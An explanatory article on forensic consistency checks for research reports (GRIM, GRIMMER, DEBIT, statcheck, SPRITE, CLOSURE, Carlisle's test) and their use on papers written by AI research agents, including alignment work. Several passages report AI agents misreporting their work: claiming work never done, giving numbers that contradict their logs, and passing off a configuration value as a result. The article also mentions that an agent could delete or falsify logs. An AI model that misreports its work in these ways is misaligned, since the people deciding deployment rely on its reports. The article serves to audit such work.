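# Automated integrity checks for AI-written alignment research

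## What is an integrity check, and why does AI-written safety research need one?

An integrity check tests whether a research report is consistent with itself, with its data, or with the record of the work behind it. It does not assess whether the conclusion is important or true. Many established checks come from psychology, where readers often have only the published paper. These checks now matter for reports written by AI research agents, which are language models that use tools to plan experiments, run them, and write up the results. Some of those experiments are about the safety of AI systems.

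The simplest checks need only arithmetic. Suppose a paper reports that 25 people rated a film in whole numbers from 1 to 7, and that the average rating was 4.37. The ratings must add up to a whole number, so the average must be a whole number divided by 25. A total of 109 gives 4.36 and a total of 110 gives 4.40, so 25 such ratings cannot average 4.37.

Something in the paper is therefore wrong, but the arithmetic doesn't show what. Perhaps 27 people answered and the authors wrote 25, since 118 divided by 27 does give 4.37. Somebody may have typed a 7 for a 6, the questionnaire may have allowed fractions of a point, or the authors may have made the number up. The arithmetic also doesn't show whether people liked the film. With 25 people, a quarter of all two-decimal values are possible averages, so a number invented at random would pass the check about one time in four, and someone who knew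 about the check could always invent one that passes.

### Forensic metascience

*Meta-science or Meta-research*, by Collins, Kalandadze and colleagues, defines metascience as the scientific study of science. Its forensic branch examines individual papers. Heathers (2025), in *An Introduction to Forensic Metascience*, describes the work as using digital tools, statistical observations or human faculties to assess whether the empirical features of scientific statements are consistent. Those features can be numerical (like the film rating), visual or textual. James Heathers, a research scientist who helped devise several of the tests, wrote the book for journalists and research integrity officers as well as scientists.

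Heathers describes the analysis as "designed to modify trust". Finding fraud is only its most visible result, though outsiders tend to see the field as a hunt for cheats. A check raises or lowers a reader's confidence in a paper. One impossible average in an otherwise orderly paper should lower that confidence a little, while a dozen across its tables should lower it a lot. Motulsky, in *Book Review*, likewise notes that finding an inconsistency with Heathers's methods does not automatically prove misconduct. Practitioners prefer the word "inconsistency" because usually nobody knows at first where the error came from.

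### The basic terms, in one invented experiment

A company wants to know whether a new training method makes its language model better at refusing jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. To find out, the company needs a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items and a rule for scoring them. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) names HarmBench as a public benchmark for jailbreaks and MASK as one for deception. In this invented example, the company's benchmark has 100 jailbreak prompts, and the score is the number that the model refuses.

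Training a model involves random choices, such as the order of the training examples. A random-number generator makes these choices, and the random seed is the number that starts the generator. Different seeds produce slightly different models, so careful researchers repeat the training with several. Suppose that, with three seeds each, the new method scores 81, 84 and 91, and the old method scores 70, 74 and 75.

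The mean, or average, is 85.3 for the new method and 73.0 for the old. The standard deviation, which measures how widely results spread around their mean, is 5.1 for the new method and 2.6 for the old. To judge whether the 12.3-point gap is more than luck, researchers use a test statistic, a single number that summarizes the comparison. In the ordinary t-test, this is the gap divided by the amount of variation expected from chance alone, which gives t = 3.7. The p-value is the probability of getting a test statistic at least that far from zero if the two methods were equally good. Here it is about 0.02, and many fields treat anything under 0.05 as "statistically significant".

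A checker can test these numbers against each other. The means, standard deviations and number of seeds determine t, and t and the number of seeds determine p. If a report of this experiment gave t = 3.7 and p = 0.002, a reader could tell that one of the figures was wrong without seeing the models.

Each of the 600 answers also has to be labelled as a refusal or not, often by an AI judge, a language model that grades text against written criteria. Auditors also use AI judges to grade whole papers and the files behind them, and the verdicts depend on the choice of judge. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had a second AI judge re-grade 30 papers by AI agents against the same criteria as the first, and it passed twice as many. The judges differed in software and file access as well as in the underlying model, so the comparison does not show which difference caused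 the gap.

### Error, misattribution, selection and fabrication

The jailbreak experiment could go wrong on its way into a report in several ways, which readers often run together under the word "fabrication".

An honest error is an unintentional mistake, such as a typo that turns 85.3 into 83.5 or a bug in the scoring code that counts some refusals twice.

Misattribution means reporting a real number as the result of a different experiment, metric or run. For example, the author might present 85.3 as the model's score on unseen jailbreaks, when it came from prompts that were also in the training data.

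Selective reporting misleads by omission, even though everything on the page may be accurate. For example, an author might run three seeds and report only the one that scored 91.

Fabrication is reporting a result that no experiment or calculation produced: a score of 94 for a larger model that nobody trained.

Official rules categorize these problems differently. The US Office of Research Integrity counts both fabrication and falsification as misconduct. Falsification includes omitting results so that the record misrepresents the research, so selective reporting can qualify. Honest error is expressly excluded. Misattribution has no category of its own. It would count as falsification if someone moved a number on purpose, but as honest error if they copied it from the wrong row by accident.

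That question of purpose is hard to answer about people and harder still about software. How a number relates to the work is easier to establish, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues sort AI agents' claims on that basis. Their human annotators marked a number "not found" when nothing in the agent's files supported it. That label doesn't mean the agent invented the number, since it may have computed the value and never saved it. The distinction matters because invented numbers need a different remedy from real numbers that appear in the wrong place.

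### Three levels of evidence

How much a checker can establish depends on what the checker has to work with.

With **the paper alone**, one can test whether the reported facts are consistent with each other. Percentages should add to 100, p-values should follow from their test statistics, and averages should be mathematically possible. In the jailbreak example, these checks catch the swapped digits in 83.5, because the mean of three whole numbers, rounded to one decimal place, must end in .0, .3 or .7. They don't catch the misattributed 85.3, the hand-picked 91 or the invented 94.

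**The raw data** are the individual observations, such as one row for each participant or each prompt. A checker can use them to recompute every average, look for duplicated rows and count the cases that the authors dropped. *Fabrication in a study about honesty* (Samsa, 2024) divides a typical forensic analysis into three steps: verify the raw data file, verify that the file used for the statistics follows from it, and verify that the statistics are appropriate. Samsa applied these steps to a manuscript that was later retracted, concentrating on the first. There was no outside source to compare the raw file against, so Samsa could judge it only by its internal consistency and plausibility. Checking the raw data therefore has the same limitation as checking the paper alone, because a consistent and plausible file doesn't prove that anyone collected the data.

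**The full run record** consists of the code, settings, logs and result files that an experiment leaves behind. Readers of conventionally published research seldom see it. An AI agent works on a computer, so its operator can keep the whole record. In the benchmark from *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 scientific papers and had to submit their code and logs with each paper they wrote. One rule was that numbers in the paper must trace to an entry in the logs.

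A run record lets the checker find out which run a number came from, which can overturn a result that looked sound at the other levels. In one submission to that benchmark, an agent reported 0.1000 as the result obtained by a particular encoder, a component that turns sensor readings into a form a model can use. The value is possible and appears 24 times in the agent's files, so a search for the number alone would have accepted it. But when Alfaqeeh and colleagues matched the agent's sentence against those 24 entries, the closest fit was a configuration setting, fixed before the experiment. Their annotator, who could consult the files, judged that the value did not belong to the result described.

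| Kind of wrong report | Paper alone | Raw data | Full run record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Visible if the slip makes two figures clash | Recomputing the figures exposes most slips | Bugs in the code come within reach as well |
| Misattribution | Usually invisible | Visible if the data carry labels for model, metric and run | Visible if the files show which run produced what |
| Selective reporting | Usually invisible | Visible only if the omitted results are in the file | Visible if every run left a log |
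| Fabrication | Visible if the invented figures clash | Visible if the data are missing or implausible | Suspected when no run produced the number, though it may have gone unsaved |

Even the entries in the right-hand column hold only under some conditions. An agent can delete a log or write a false one, and a number that can be traced exactly to its run may still come from a badly designed experiment.

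### Why AI-written safety research needs the checks

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems behave as people intend, and to find out whether they do. Anthropic's *Alignment* page describes its team's task as understanding the risks of AI models and keeping future ones helpful, honest and harmless. Part of the work is training models, and part is measuring known failures such as deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A typical paper proposes a change in training and reports how far a benchmark score moved, much as in the invented experiment.

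AI agents now do some of this work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents that Anthropic calls automated alignment researchers work on reducing ten kinds of alignment failure, from searching the literature to training the model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI adds that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher. When agents can propose and run experiments so easily, confidence in the results may become scarce. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) similarly suggests that the core bottleneck could move from generating ideas to evaluating them.

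People still make the decisions that rest on these results. OpenAI says that people decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* places alignment testing at internal deployment, before public release. Suppose the company with the jailbreak benchmark will release a model only if it refuses at least 90 of 100 attacks. The person deciding may never open the logs, so the decision could depend on whether the report gives the best seed's score, 91, or the mean, 85.3.

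Mistakes of this kind may also take a long time to find. If a paper wrongly claims that a method makes training faster, the next team to try it will probably notice. A wrong claim that a model has stopped deceiving people is harder to catch, because successful deception shows few signs. On tasks that people judge poorly, an automated researcher's errors could never be found.

There is already evidence that AI agents' papers can misreport the work the agents did. In the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, 114 of the 135 submissions failed the integrity criteria, most often because the paper reported work the agent had never done or numbers that contradicted the logs. The standard was strict, since failing one criterion was enough to fail a submission, and an AI judge did the grading. The benchmark covered subjects such as physics, chemistry and computing, and included no alignment experiments.

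Agents do not always make their results look better than they are. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two case studies in AI research and a survey in which 7 of 11 respondents expected the agent to cherry-pick its results or "p-hack" (try analyses until one comes out significant). When the researchers read the agents' code and the raw record of their model calls, they were surprised to find the opposite. The agents had started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results, a change that readers could not have seen from the finished papers alone.

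## How do the established consistency checks work?

The statistics in a results table depend on one another. A sample size limits which means are possible, a test statistic fixes its p-value, and the ends of a rating scale limit how far the answers can spread. Most of the established checks use one of these relationships to calculate which values are possible, then compare them with what the authors reported. The rest need either the raw data or the table that describes the groups in a randomised trial. All the checks make assumptions about how the authors measured, counted and rounded, and false alarms usually occur because one of those assumptions is wrong.

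### GRIM: is the mean possible?

The film rating of 4.37 fails the GRIM test, which Nick Brown and James Heathers introduced in 2016. GRIM stands for "granularity-related inconsistency of means", where granularity is the spacing between the values an average can take. The mean of N whole numbers is always a multiple of 1/N, so twenty ratings can average 3.45 (69/20) or 3.50 (70/20), but not 3.47.

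*Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) gives the general rule, with an allowance for rounding. Let M be the printed mean and h half a unit in its last decimal place, which is 0.005 for a mean printed to two places. The true total must then satisfy

(M − h) × N ≤ total < (M + h) × N

and the mean passes if a whole number lies in that interval. For a mean of 3.47 and N = 20, the interval runs from 69.3 to 69.5 and contains none.

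The test detects fewer invented means as the number of ratings, N, grows. Twenty ratings can produce only 20 of the 100 two-decimal values from 3.00 to 3.99, so about 80% of invented means would fail. The share that fails is 1 − N/100, which is 50% with 50 ratings and 10% with 90. At N = 100, every two-decimal mean is possible, so the test can't rule any out. The same happens at N = 10 for means reported to one decimal place and at N = 1,000 for means reported to three.

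False alarms mostly come from misunderstanding what the authors averaged. GRIM applies to whole numbers, such as rating-scale answers and symptom counts. It doesn't apply to ages calculated from dates of birth, since those can be fractions of a year. The number of people can also be wrong, as it might be for the film rating if somebody skipped the question.

Scales made of several questions cause a subtler problem. The guide to the *GRIMMER* function in scrutiny, Lukas Jung's free package for the statistics language R, gives an example with six invented means from 40 people who each answered three questions. Treating each person's score as a single whole number makes three of the six means fail. But each person supplied three whole numbers, so the correct divisor is 120, and all six pass. Any two-decimal mean would pass with a divisor of 120, so the correction removes the test's power along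 with the false alarms. The same problem arose in a published dispute over experiments on whether men can smell women's sexual arousal. A critic applied GRIM to the experiments, and several means looked impossible. The experimenters replied that each score combined two or three ratings, and with the larger divisor some of those means became possible.

The result also depends on how the mean was rounded. With 16 people, a mean printed as 3.4 passes, because totals of 54 and 55 both fit. If the original figure was 3.40 and software dropped the final zero, the mean fails, because no total gives 3.40. The direction of rounding matters for exact halves. A total of 227 from 40 people gives 5.675, which becomes 5.68 if halves round up and 5.67 if they round down. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications* assumes that halves round up and classes a printed 5.67 as a borderline failure.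 The default in scrutiny accepts either direction, so the same mean would pass. The commentary advises checkers to report a failure conditionally, saying that the mean is inconsistent if the answers were whole numbers and N is correct.

### GRIMMER: does the standard deviation fit the mean?

A mean can pass GRIM and still appear beside an impossible standard deviation (SD). Jordan Anaya found regularities in the possible SDs by simulating very large numbers of samples, and named the resulting test GRIMMER. Allard later derived a version with ordinary algebra, and this is the one that scrutiny uses. It starts from a standard formula for the square of the SD, where s is the SD and Σx² is the sum of the squared answers:

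s² = (Σx² − N × M²) / (N − 1)

Rearranging it gives

Σx² = (N − 1) × s² + N × M²

The square of a whole number is a whole number, so Σx² must be one too. If ten people give whole-number answers with a reported mean of 2.50 and an SD of 1.00, the sum of squares comes to 9 × 1.00² + 10 × 2.50², or 71.5. Rounding can't explain the fraction. An SD reported as 1.00 could be anything from 0.995 to 1.005, which puts the sum of squares between 71.41 and 71.59, a range that contains no whole number.

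Allard adds a condition on odd and even numbers. Squaring an odd number gives an odd number and squaring an even number gives an even one, so the sum of the squares and the plain total must be both odd or both even. Here the total is 25. An SD of 1.03 would correspond to a sum of squares of 72, which is whole but even, so 1.03 is impossible too. The nearest possible SDs are 0.97, from a sum of 71, and 1.08, from a sum of 73. The same condition rules out the SD in Allard's example from a real paper, in which 18 people rated how guilty they felt about what they had eaten. The mean was 3.44 and the SD, to two decimals, was 2.47. The only sum of squares that fits is 317, which is odd, but the ratings add up to 62, which is even.

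To see how much GRIMMER adds, Allard ran it on every two-decimal combination of a mean from 1 to 7 and an SD from 0 to 4, for samples of 5 to 50 people. Of these roughly 11 million combinations, GRIMMER rejected about half of those that GRIM had passed. It also accepted all 100,000 samples that Allard generated at random, as a sound test should with real whole-number data.

GRIMMER loses power as the sample size or the SD grows. For a fixed total, the sum of squares changes in steps of 2, so the possible SDs are about 1/((N − 1) × SD) apart. With ten people and an SD near 1, the gap is 0.11, as in the example. With 50 people and an SD of 2, it is about 0.01, so nearly every two-decimal SD is possible. GRIM would still reject half of all invented means at that sample size.

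GRIMMER can go wrong for all the same reasons as GRIM, and the SD adds others. Authors sometimes mislabel the standard error, which is the SD divided by the square root of N, as the SD. Some software also calculates the SD by dividing by N instead of N − 1, so a careful checker tries that formula as well. In the example with ten people, it gives a sum of squares of 72.5, so the SD of 1.00 remains impossible.

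### DEBIT: standard deviations of yes/no data

If every answer is yes or no, coded as 1 or 0, the mean and N determine the SD completely. Squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing, so the sum of squares equals the plain total, N × M. Putting that into the formula for the SD gives

s = √( N/(N − 1) × M × (1 − M) )

The descriptive binary test, or DEBIT, by Heathers and Brown, checks whether the mean, standard deviation (SD) and sample size reported for binary data are consistent. The guide to the *DEBIT* function in the R package scrutiny starts with a mean of 0.35, an SD of 0.18 and a sample of 20. Binary data with that mean and sample size would have an SD of 0.49, so the three numbers cannot all be right.

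DEBIT still works in large samples, where GRIM has no power, because the factor N/(N − 1) approaches 1. In another of scrutiny's examples, the reported mean for 1,683 people is 0.19 and the reported SD is 0.35, but the SD should be 0.39. The package can also test neighbouring values to see whether a small error might explain the mismatch. A mean of 0.14 or 0.15 would fit the reported SD, so somebody may have mistyped a digit. DEBIT is weakest when the mean is near 0.5. For a large sample, every mean from 0.43 to 0.57 gives an SD of 0.50, so the test will miss a wrong mean in that range.

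The most likely false alarm comes from averages that look like yes/no data. Suppose 20 people each answer ten questions and the paper reports the average share of correct answers. A mean of 0.35 with an SD of 0.18 would be ordinary, because each person's score can be 0.1 or 0.4 as well as 0 or 1. The software rejects means outside the range from 0 to 1 but cannot detect this case, so the user has to know what each row of the data represents.

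### statcheck: does the p-value follow from the test?

Many papers in psychology print a test result in a fixed format, such as t(28) = 2.20, p = .01. The number in brackets is the degrees of freedom. For an ordinary comparison of two groups, this is the number of people minus 2, so this result came from 30 people. A t of 2.20 with 28 degrees of freedom gives a two-sided p-value of about .036, so at least one of the three printed numbers is wrong.

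The program statcheck, by Sacha Epskamp and Michèle Nuijten, automates this comparison. *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2015) describes how it works. The program converts an article to plain text, searches for results in the American Psychological Association's format, and recalculates each p-value. It marks a printed p-value that disagrees with the recalculated one as an inconsistency, or as a "gross inconsistency" if the two fall on opposite sides of .05. The printed .01 in the example is an ordinary inconsistency because both .01 and .036 are below .05, while a printed .06 would be a gross one.

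Statcheck allows for rounding. For example, a paper might report t(28) = 2.0 with p < .05. A t of exactly 2.0 gives p = .055, which seems to contradict the claim. But the 2.0 could have been rounded from any value between 1.95 and 2.05, and the p-values for that range run from .0498 to .0613. Since part of the range lies below .05, statcheck accepts the result.

Authors' choices of analysis, such as using a one-sided test, are harder to allow for. A one-sided test looks for a difference in one direction only, which normally halves the p-value. If halving would make a result consistent, statcheck accepts it as long as "one-tailed", "one-sided" or "directional" appears anywhere in the article. This avoids some false alarms, but an unrelated use of "directional" could also lead statcheck to accept a real mistake.

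The version that Nuijten and colleagues tested does not account for corrections for multiple testing, such as the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. With this correction, an author who ran three tests would properly report p = .11 for t(28) = 2.20, but the program would calculate .036 and mark a gross inconsistency. It also flags p = .000 because a p-value cannot be exactly zero, although statistics software often prints very small values that way. *Data sharing upon request and statistical consistency errors in psychology* reports that the program also misreads some results, for example when an author writes a decimal comma instead of a point. The researchers in that study checked every flagged result against the original paper.

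The program does not check results in any other format. Nuijten and colleagues compared it with a manual search of 49 articles and found that it detected about two-thirds of the results found by hand. Most of the results it missed were in tables or had an extra number between the test statistic and the p-value.

### SPRITE and CLOSURE: which datasets would fit?

GRIM and GRIMMER ignore the ends of the scale, so they can miss a mean and SD that look fine separately but are impossible together. Suppose 20 people answer on a scale from 1 to 7 and the mean is 1.50. Their answers total 30. If everyone chose 1, the total would be 20, which leaves 10 points to distribute. The spread is greatest when as few people as possible hold those points, so one person answers 7, one answers 5, and the other 18 answer 1. The SD is then 1.57, the largest possible. If a paper reported an SD of 1.90, at least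 one of the reported numbers would be wrong.

In *Recovering data from summary statistics*, Heathers, Anaya and colleagues describe SPRITE (sample parameter reconstruction via iterative techniques), which finds such limits by searching for datasets. It starts with a random set of answers that has the right mean. It then raises one answer and lowers another by the same amount, which changes the SD but not the mean. It repeats such moves, bringing the SD closer to the printed value, until it finds a match or runs out of attempts. For example, if the 20 answers were ten 1s and ten 2s, the SD would be 0.51. Changing one 2 to a 3 and another 2 to a 1 would raise it to 0.61.

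A successful search shows what the raw data might have looked like. For a mean of 1.50 and an SD of 1.00, exactly two datasets exist:

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in dataset A | 14 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| People in dataset B | 15 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the paper also reported that half the participants chose 2 or more, it would contradict itself, because at most six of them could have. SPRITE's users can add details like this as restrictions. They can fix the number of people who gave a certain answer and let the search rearrange the other answers.

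A failed search is weaker evidence, since SPRITE tries random moves and can get stuck. Such failures are rare. Heathers and colleagues ran SPRITE 294 times on samples of 2 to 99 people, and it found a dataset every time. They still recommend confirming an apparent impossibility with an exact method, and suggest CORVIDS, which solves the underlying equations and returns every possible dataset. However, its running time grows exponentially with sample size.

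CLOSURE (complete listing of original samples of underlying raw evidence) is a newer exact method that lists every possible dataset matching the reported statistics. Nathanael Larigaldie wrote the algorithm, and Jung's R package *unsum* provides a fast version. If CLOSURE finds no dataset, the reported numbers cannot all be correct. In the package's demonstration, 130 people answer on a scale from 1 to 5, with a mean of 2.7 and an SD of 1.9. The program lists 5,359 possible datasets, in which on average 88% of the answers are 1 or 5. That would be believable for a question on which people hold extreme views, but odd for one about room temperature.

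Reconstruction most often goes wrong in such judgements. Heathers and colleagues examined a study in which 45 children took an average of 19.4 carrots, with an SD of 19.9. Nobody had stated a maximum, so they tried several. The numbers were impossible unless some children had taken about 40 carrots, which seemed absurd. A later correction explained that these were matchstick carrots, each a quarter of a whole one, so the amount was realistic. The study had other problems, and the journal eventually retracted it. The number of reconstructed datasets is also easy to misread. If only one of 50 reconstructions includes a 36-year-old, that doesn't mean there was a 2% chance that the study included one.

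### Repeated rows and digit patterns

With the raw data, a checker can also look for signs that someone copied or invented part of the file.

A repeated row is more suspicious when more different rows were possible. Suppose 200 people answer ten questions on a scale from 1 to 7. There are about 282 million ways to fill in the questionnaire and 19,900 pairs of people. If all the answers were equally likely, the chance that at least two people matched would be about 1 in 14,000. Real answers cluster, so the true chance is higher. For example, people who tick 4 all the way down will match each other. With only three yes/no questions, there are eight possible rows, so 200 people are bound to produce duplicates. A checker therefore has to estimate how many repeats honest data would contain. Even an unmistakable copy may be an accident, such as somebody pasting the same batch into the file twice.

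Copies can also be partial or altered. For instance, one column might contain 12.1, 14.7, 13.2 and 15.8, and another the same numbers plus 3: 15.1, 17.7, 16.2 and 18.8. In a list of error-detection software, Jung describes a package called twopointzerothree that searches for matching sequences, whether identical or differing by a constant, and a tool called sequenceSniffer that looks for repetitions. Perfectly matched columns often have innocent explanations, such as a temperature recorded in both Celsius and kelvin, or a missing measurement that the researchers filled in with the previous one.

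Digit tests compare how often each digit appears with how often it should. The best known uses Benford's law, which describes the first digits of many collections of naturally occurring numbers:

share of numbers that begin with d = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, about 30% of the numbers in a dataset should begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. The law works best for quantities that range over several powers of ten, such as the populations of towns. It is useless for answers on a scale from 1 to 7, or for the heights of adults in centimetres, nearly all of which begin with 1.

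The last digit is often more useful for measurements. If an instrument is precise enough, the digits from 0 to 9 should be about equally common in the last place, so each should appear about 20 times in 200 blood-pressure readings. Suppose 0 and 5 appear 36 times each and the other eight digits 16 times each. The chi-squared statistic measures the mismatch. It is calculated by squaring the difference between each count and 20, dividing by 20, and adding up the results. Here it is 32.0, and a value that large would occur by chance in about 2 of every 10,000 samples. The readings are clearly not what a precise instrument would give, but a nurse who sometimes rounds dial readings to the nearest 5 would produce the same pattern.

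### Carlisle's test: are the groups too alike or too different?

In a randomised trial, chance determines which treatment each participant receives. Reports of trials usually include a baseline table, which compares the groups before treatment on characteristics such as age and weight. John Carlisle, a British anaesthetist, used these tables to look for trials in which treatments had not been assigned at random. He applied the method to 5,087 trials in *Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling* (2017).

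Random groups should differ by a predictable amount. The p-values for differences in age, weight and other baseline characteristics should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with about one in twenty below .05 and about one in twenty above .95. *Automated detection of over- and under-dispersion in baseline tables* explains that some people who invent a trial make the groups very similar so that reviewers will have nothing to question. Others make them too different, probably because they don't know what random groups look like.

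Klang and Olsson (2026), in *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample*, set out the calculation as follows:

1. Take the mean, SD and group size for every continuous characteristic in the table. Leave out categories such as sex.
2. Calculate a p-value for the difference between the groups in two or three ways, including 100,000 computer simulations.
3. Subtract each p-value from 1, and for each characteristic keep the result closest to 0.5, which is the least suspicious.
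4. Combine the results into one number for the whole trial. Stouffer's method does this by converting each to a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, adding the positions, dividing by the square root of how many there are, and converting back.

Because of the subtraction, a final number near 0 means the groups are very similar, and one near 1 means they are very different.

Suppose a trial has two groups of 50, with mean ages of 45.00 and 45.15 and an SD of 12 in each. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 2.4 years, which is 12 × √(2/50). The actual difference is 0.15 years, so t is 0.06 and the p-value is .95. Subtracting this from 1 gives .05, the probability of a difference this small or smaller. That is unremarkable for one characteristic, but suppose all five characteristics in the table give .05. Each corresponds to −1.645 on the normal curve. Dividing their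 sum, −8.22, by √5 gives −3.68, which corresponds to a combined probability of about .0001. Only one properly randomised trial in roughly 8,500 would have groups that similar.

That figure holds only if the five characteristics are unrelated, which they seldom are in people. Heavier people tend to have larger waists and higher blood pressure, so groups that match on weight will probably match on the others. If each pair of results had a correlation of 0.4, the combined value would be about .01 instead of .0001. Klang and Olsson left out body mass index whenever a table gave both height and weight, because it is calculated from them, and repeated their analysis with several assumed correlations.

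Rounding can also make groups look more alike than they were. If a table gives both mean ages as 45, the ordinary t-test returns a p-value of exactly 1, although the real means might have been 44.6 and 45.4. Confusing the standard error with the SD has a much larger effect. With 50 people and an SD of 12, the standard error is 1.7. If a table labels that 1.7 as the SD, an ordinary difference of 2.4 years will look about seven times as large as chance would produce. The opposite mistake, labelling an SD as a standard error, makes the groups look far too similar.

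The researchers may also have balanced the groups on purpose. For example, they might have randomised older and younger people separately, so that each treatment got equal numbers of both. *Fishing for fakes with Fisher* (2017), the statistician Stephen Senn's commentary on Carlisle's paper, quotes R. A. Fisher on the variation that an experimenter cannot remove by design and therefore randomises. Carlisle's calculation is valid only for this variation. If the researchers balanced the groups for age, the groups' ages should be more similar than chance alone would make them.

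Because of these problems, some checkers no longer assume that the p-values are evenly spread. *Data integrity of 14 randomised controlled trials* instead compared the suspect trials' p-values with those from a large number of authentic trials. Authentic trials have correlated characteristics, rounded means and varied randomisation methods, so this comparison accounts for all three, at least if the suspect trial resembles those in the collection.

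### The software

Free programs exist for all of these checks, mostly as packages for R:

| Check | Software | What the user supplies |
|---|---|---|
| GRIM, GRIMMER, DEBIT | scrutiny | Mean and N, plus the SD for GRIMMER and DEBIT |
| p-values | statcheck | The article |
| SPRITE | rsprite2, web apps | Mean, SD, N and the ends of the scale |
| CLOSURE | unsum | Mean, SD, N and the ends of the scale |
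| Repeated values and sequences | twopointzerothree, sequenceSniffer | Raw data |
| First digits | benford.analysis, jfa | A list of numbers |
| Carlisle's test | R code published by Klang and Olsson | The baseline table |

Several of these checks are still changing. The manual for Jung's *scrutiny* (2026) dates from May, and a new version of Jung's *unsum* (2026) appeared in September. Jung, Hussey and Elson's *An overview of tools for detecting irregularities in reported summary statistics* also presents a package for TIDES, a newer test. Their tools include ways to judge whether the size of a standard deviation is credible given the other statistics, which could identify values that are possible but unlikely.

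Statcheck is the only program in the table that extracts numbers from published articles automatically, so researchers can run it on thousands of papers. The others need someone to copy out the right figures and know what they measure. Even the copying takes care. In scrutiny, for example, the user has to enter a mean as text, in quotation marks, because R would store the number 3.40 as 3.4. With 16 people, dropping that zero turns an impossible mean into a possible one.

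## What have these checks caught, and how often do they raise false alarms?

Psychologists were the first to run these checks on large numbers of papers, starting with psychology journals. The two best-known surveys, one using GRIM and the other statcheck, each found at least one apparent error in about half of the papers they could test.

### Two surveys of psychology

When Brown and Heathers introduced GRIM, they tried it on 260 articles from three leading psychology journals. The articles dated from 2011 to 2015 and contained the word "Likert", which usually means that people answered on a rating scale. They could not apply GRIM to 189 of them, mostly because the samples were too large or the paper had no averages of whole numbers. Of the other 71, 36 seemed to contain at least one impossible mean, which is about half of the testable articles and 14% of all 260. Brown and Heathers rated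 the problems in 16 of the 36 as substantial.

Brown and Heathers then requested the data behind the 21 most worrying papers. Five authors refused, two of them in identical words. Brown and Heathers got the data, or enough detail to do without it, for nine papers, and all nine had at least one real reporting problem. The causes were mostly mundane. One author's spreadsheet formula had picked up the wrong cells, and several papers gave the wrong sample size, in one case because it still counted people the researchers had excluded from the analysis. Three of the nine needed formal corrections. Brown and Heathers had also made a mistake, reading a scale with several questions as a single question. The nine papers may not be representative of the 21, because the authors with the most to hide may have been the least likely to reply.

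The survey by Nuijten and colleagues was far larger because statcheck extracted the results automatically. They ran it on 30,717 articles published in eight psychology journals between 1985 and 2013, and it extracted 258,105 test results from 16,695 of them. Of those 16,695 articles, 49.6% had at least one p-value that didn't match its test statistic, and 12.9% had a gross inconsistency, one that changes whether the result is significant. Only 9.7% of the individual p-values were inconsistent, and 1.4% grossly so. The rates per article are higher because an article with many tests has more chances to contain a mistake. The *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* had the largest share of articles with an inconsistency (57.6%) but one of the lowest error rates per p-value. Error rates had mostly held steady or fallen since 1985.

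Mistakes are about as common in linguistics papers. Etemady and Roettger ran statcheck on 13 journals of experimental linguistics. Of the articles that used significance tests, 49% had at least one inconsistency, and 12% had one that might have changed a conclusion.

The errors in psychology papers tended to make results look significant. Among p-values reported as significant, 1.56% were grossly inconsistent, compared with 0.97% of those reported as non-significant. Nuijten and colleagues suggest that some authors round down on purpose or check welcome results less carefully. Journals may also be more willing to publish a paper if a typo makes it look successful. The overall effect was small, with 76.6% of the printed p-values significant, compared with 74.4% of the recalculated ones.

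Even a gross inconsistency doesn't always mean the conclusion is wrong. If somebody types F(2, 56) = 1.203 instead of 12.03, statcheck will recalculate p from the wrong F and flag a correct p-value as inconsistent.

### Brian Wansink's food studies

Brian Wansink ran the Food and Brand Lab at Cornell University, whose studies of portion sizes and school lunches received a lot of press. In November 2016, he wrote a blog post praising a visiting student who had produced several papers from a pizza-buffet dataset after the original idea had failed. Many readers thought he was describing p-hacking.

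Tim van der Zee, Jordan Anaya and Nick Brown checked four of the pizza papers using only the published numbers. In *Statistical heartburn* (2017), they listed about 150 inconsistencies. Granularity tests found impossible averages, and many of the t and F values did not follow from the means and standard deviations printed with them. Some tests had more degrees of freedom than the study had participants. The papers also reported conflicting group sizes.

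Critics soon found problems in other papers from the lab, including the carrot study that Heathers and colleagues examined with SPRITE. Journals eventually retracted more than a dozen. Arithmetic errors prompted the scrutiny, but journals often retracted papers because the original data were missing. The JAMA journals asked Cornell to vouch for six of the papers, and the university said it couldn't because it didn't have the original data. The journals retracted all six in September 2018. That month, Cornell announced that it had found misconduct, including misreported data, and that Wansink would resign.

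Numerical checks could not have caught some of the errors. One of the retracted studies tested whether stickers of the Sesame Street character Elmo made children more likely to choose an apple. The children were 3 to 5 years old, not 8 to 11 as reported in the paper.

### The ivermectin trials

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several small trials suggested that ivermectin, a drug for parasites, prevented deaths. One of the most influential, an Egyptian trial led by Ahmed Elgazzar, appeared as a preprint in November 2020. Jack Lawrence, a master's student in London, noticed that parts of its introduction seemed to be plagiarised. The trial's data file was online, protected by a password, 1234, which Lawrence guessed.

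The file contradicted the paper. For example, the paper reported four deaths among patients with mild or moderate illness who got standard treatment, but the file recorded none. Some patients had apparently died before the trial began. Brown looked for repeated rows and found 79 records that seemed to be copies of other patients' records. The preprint server withdrew the paper in July 2021.

A search for repeated rows also found the same block of 11 patients appearing again and again in the data from a Lebanese trial. The trial's authors said they had mistakenly analysed a file made for training a research assistant, and the journal retracted the paper.

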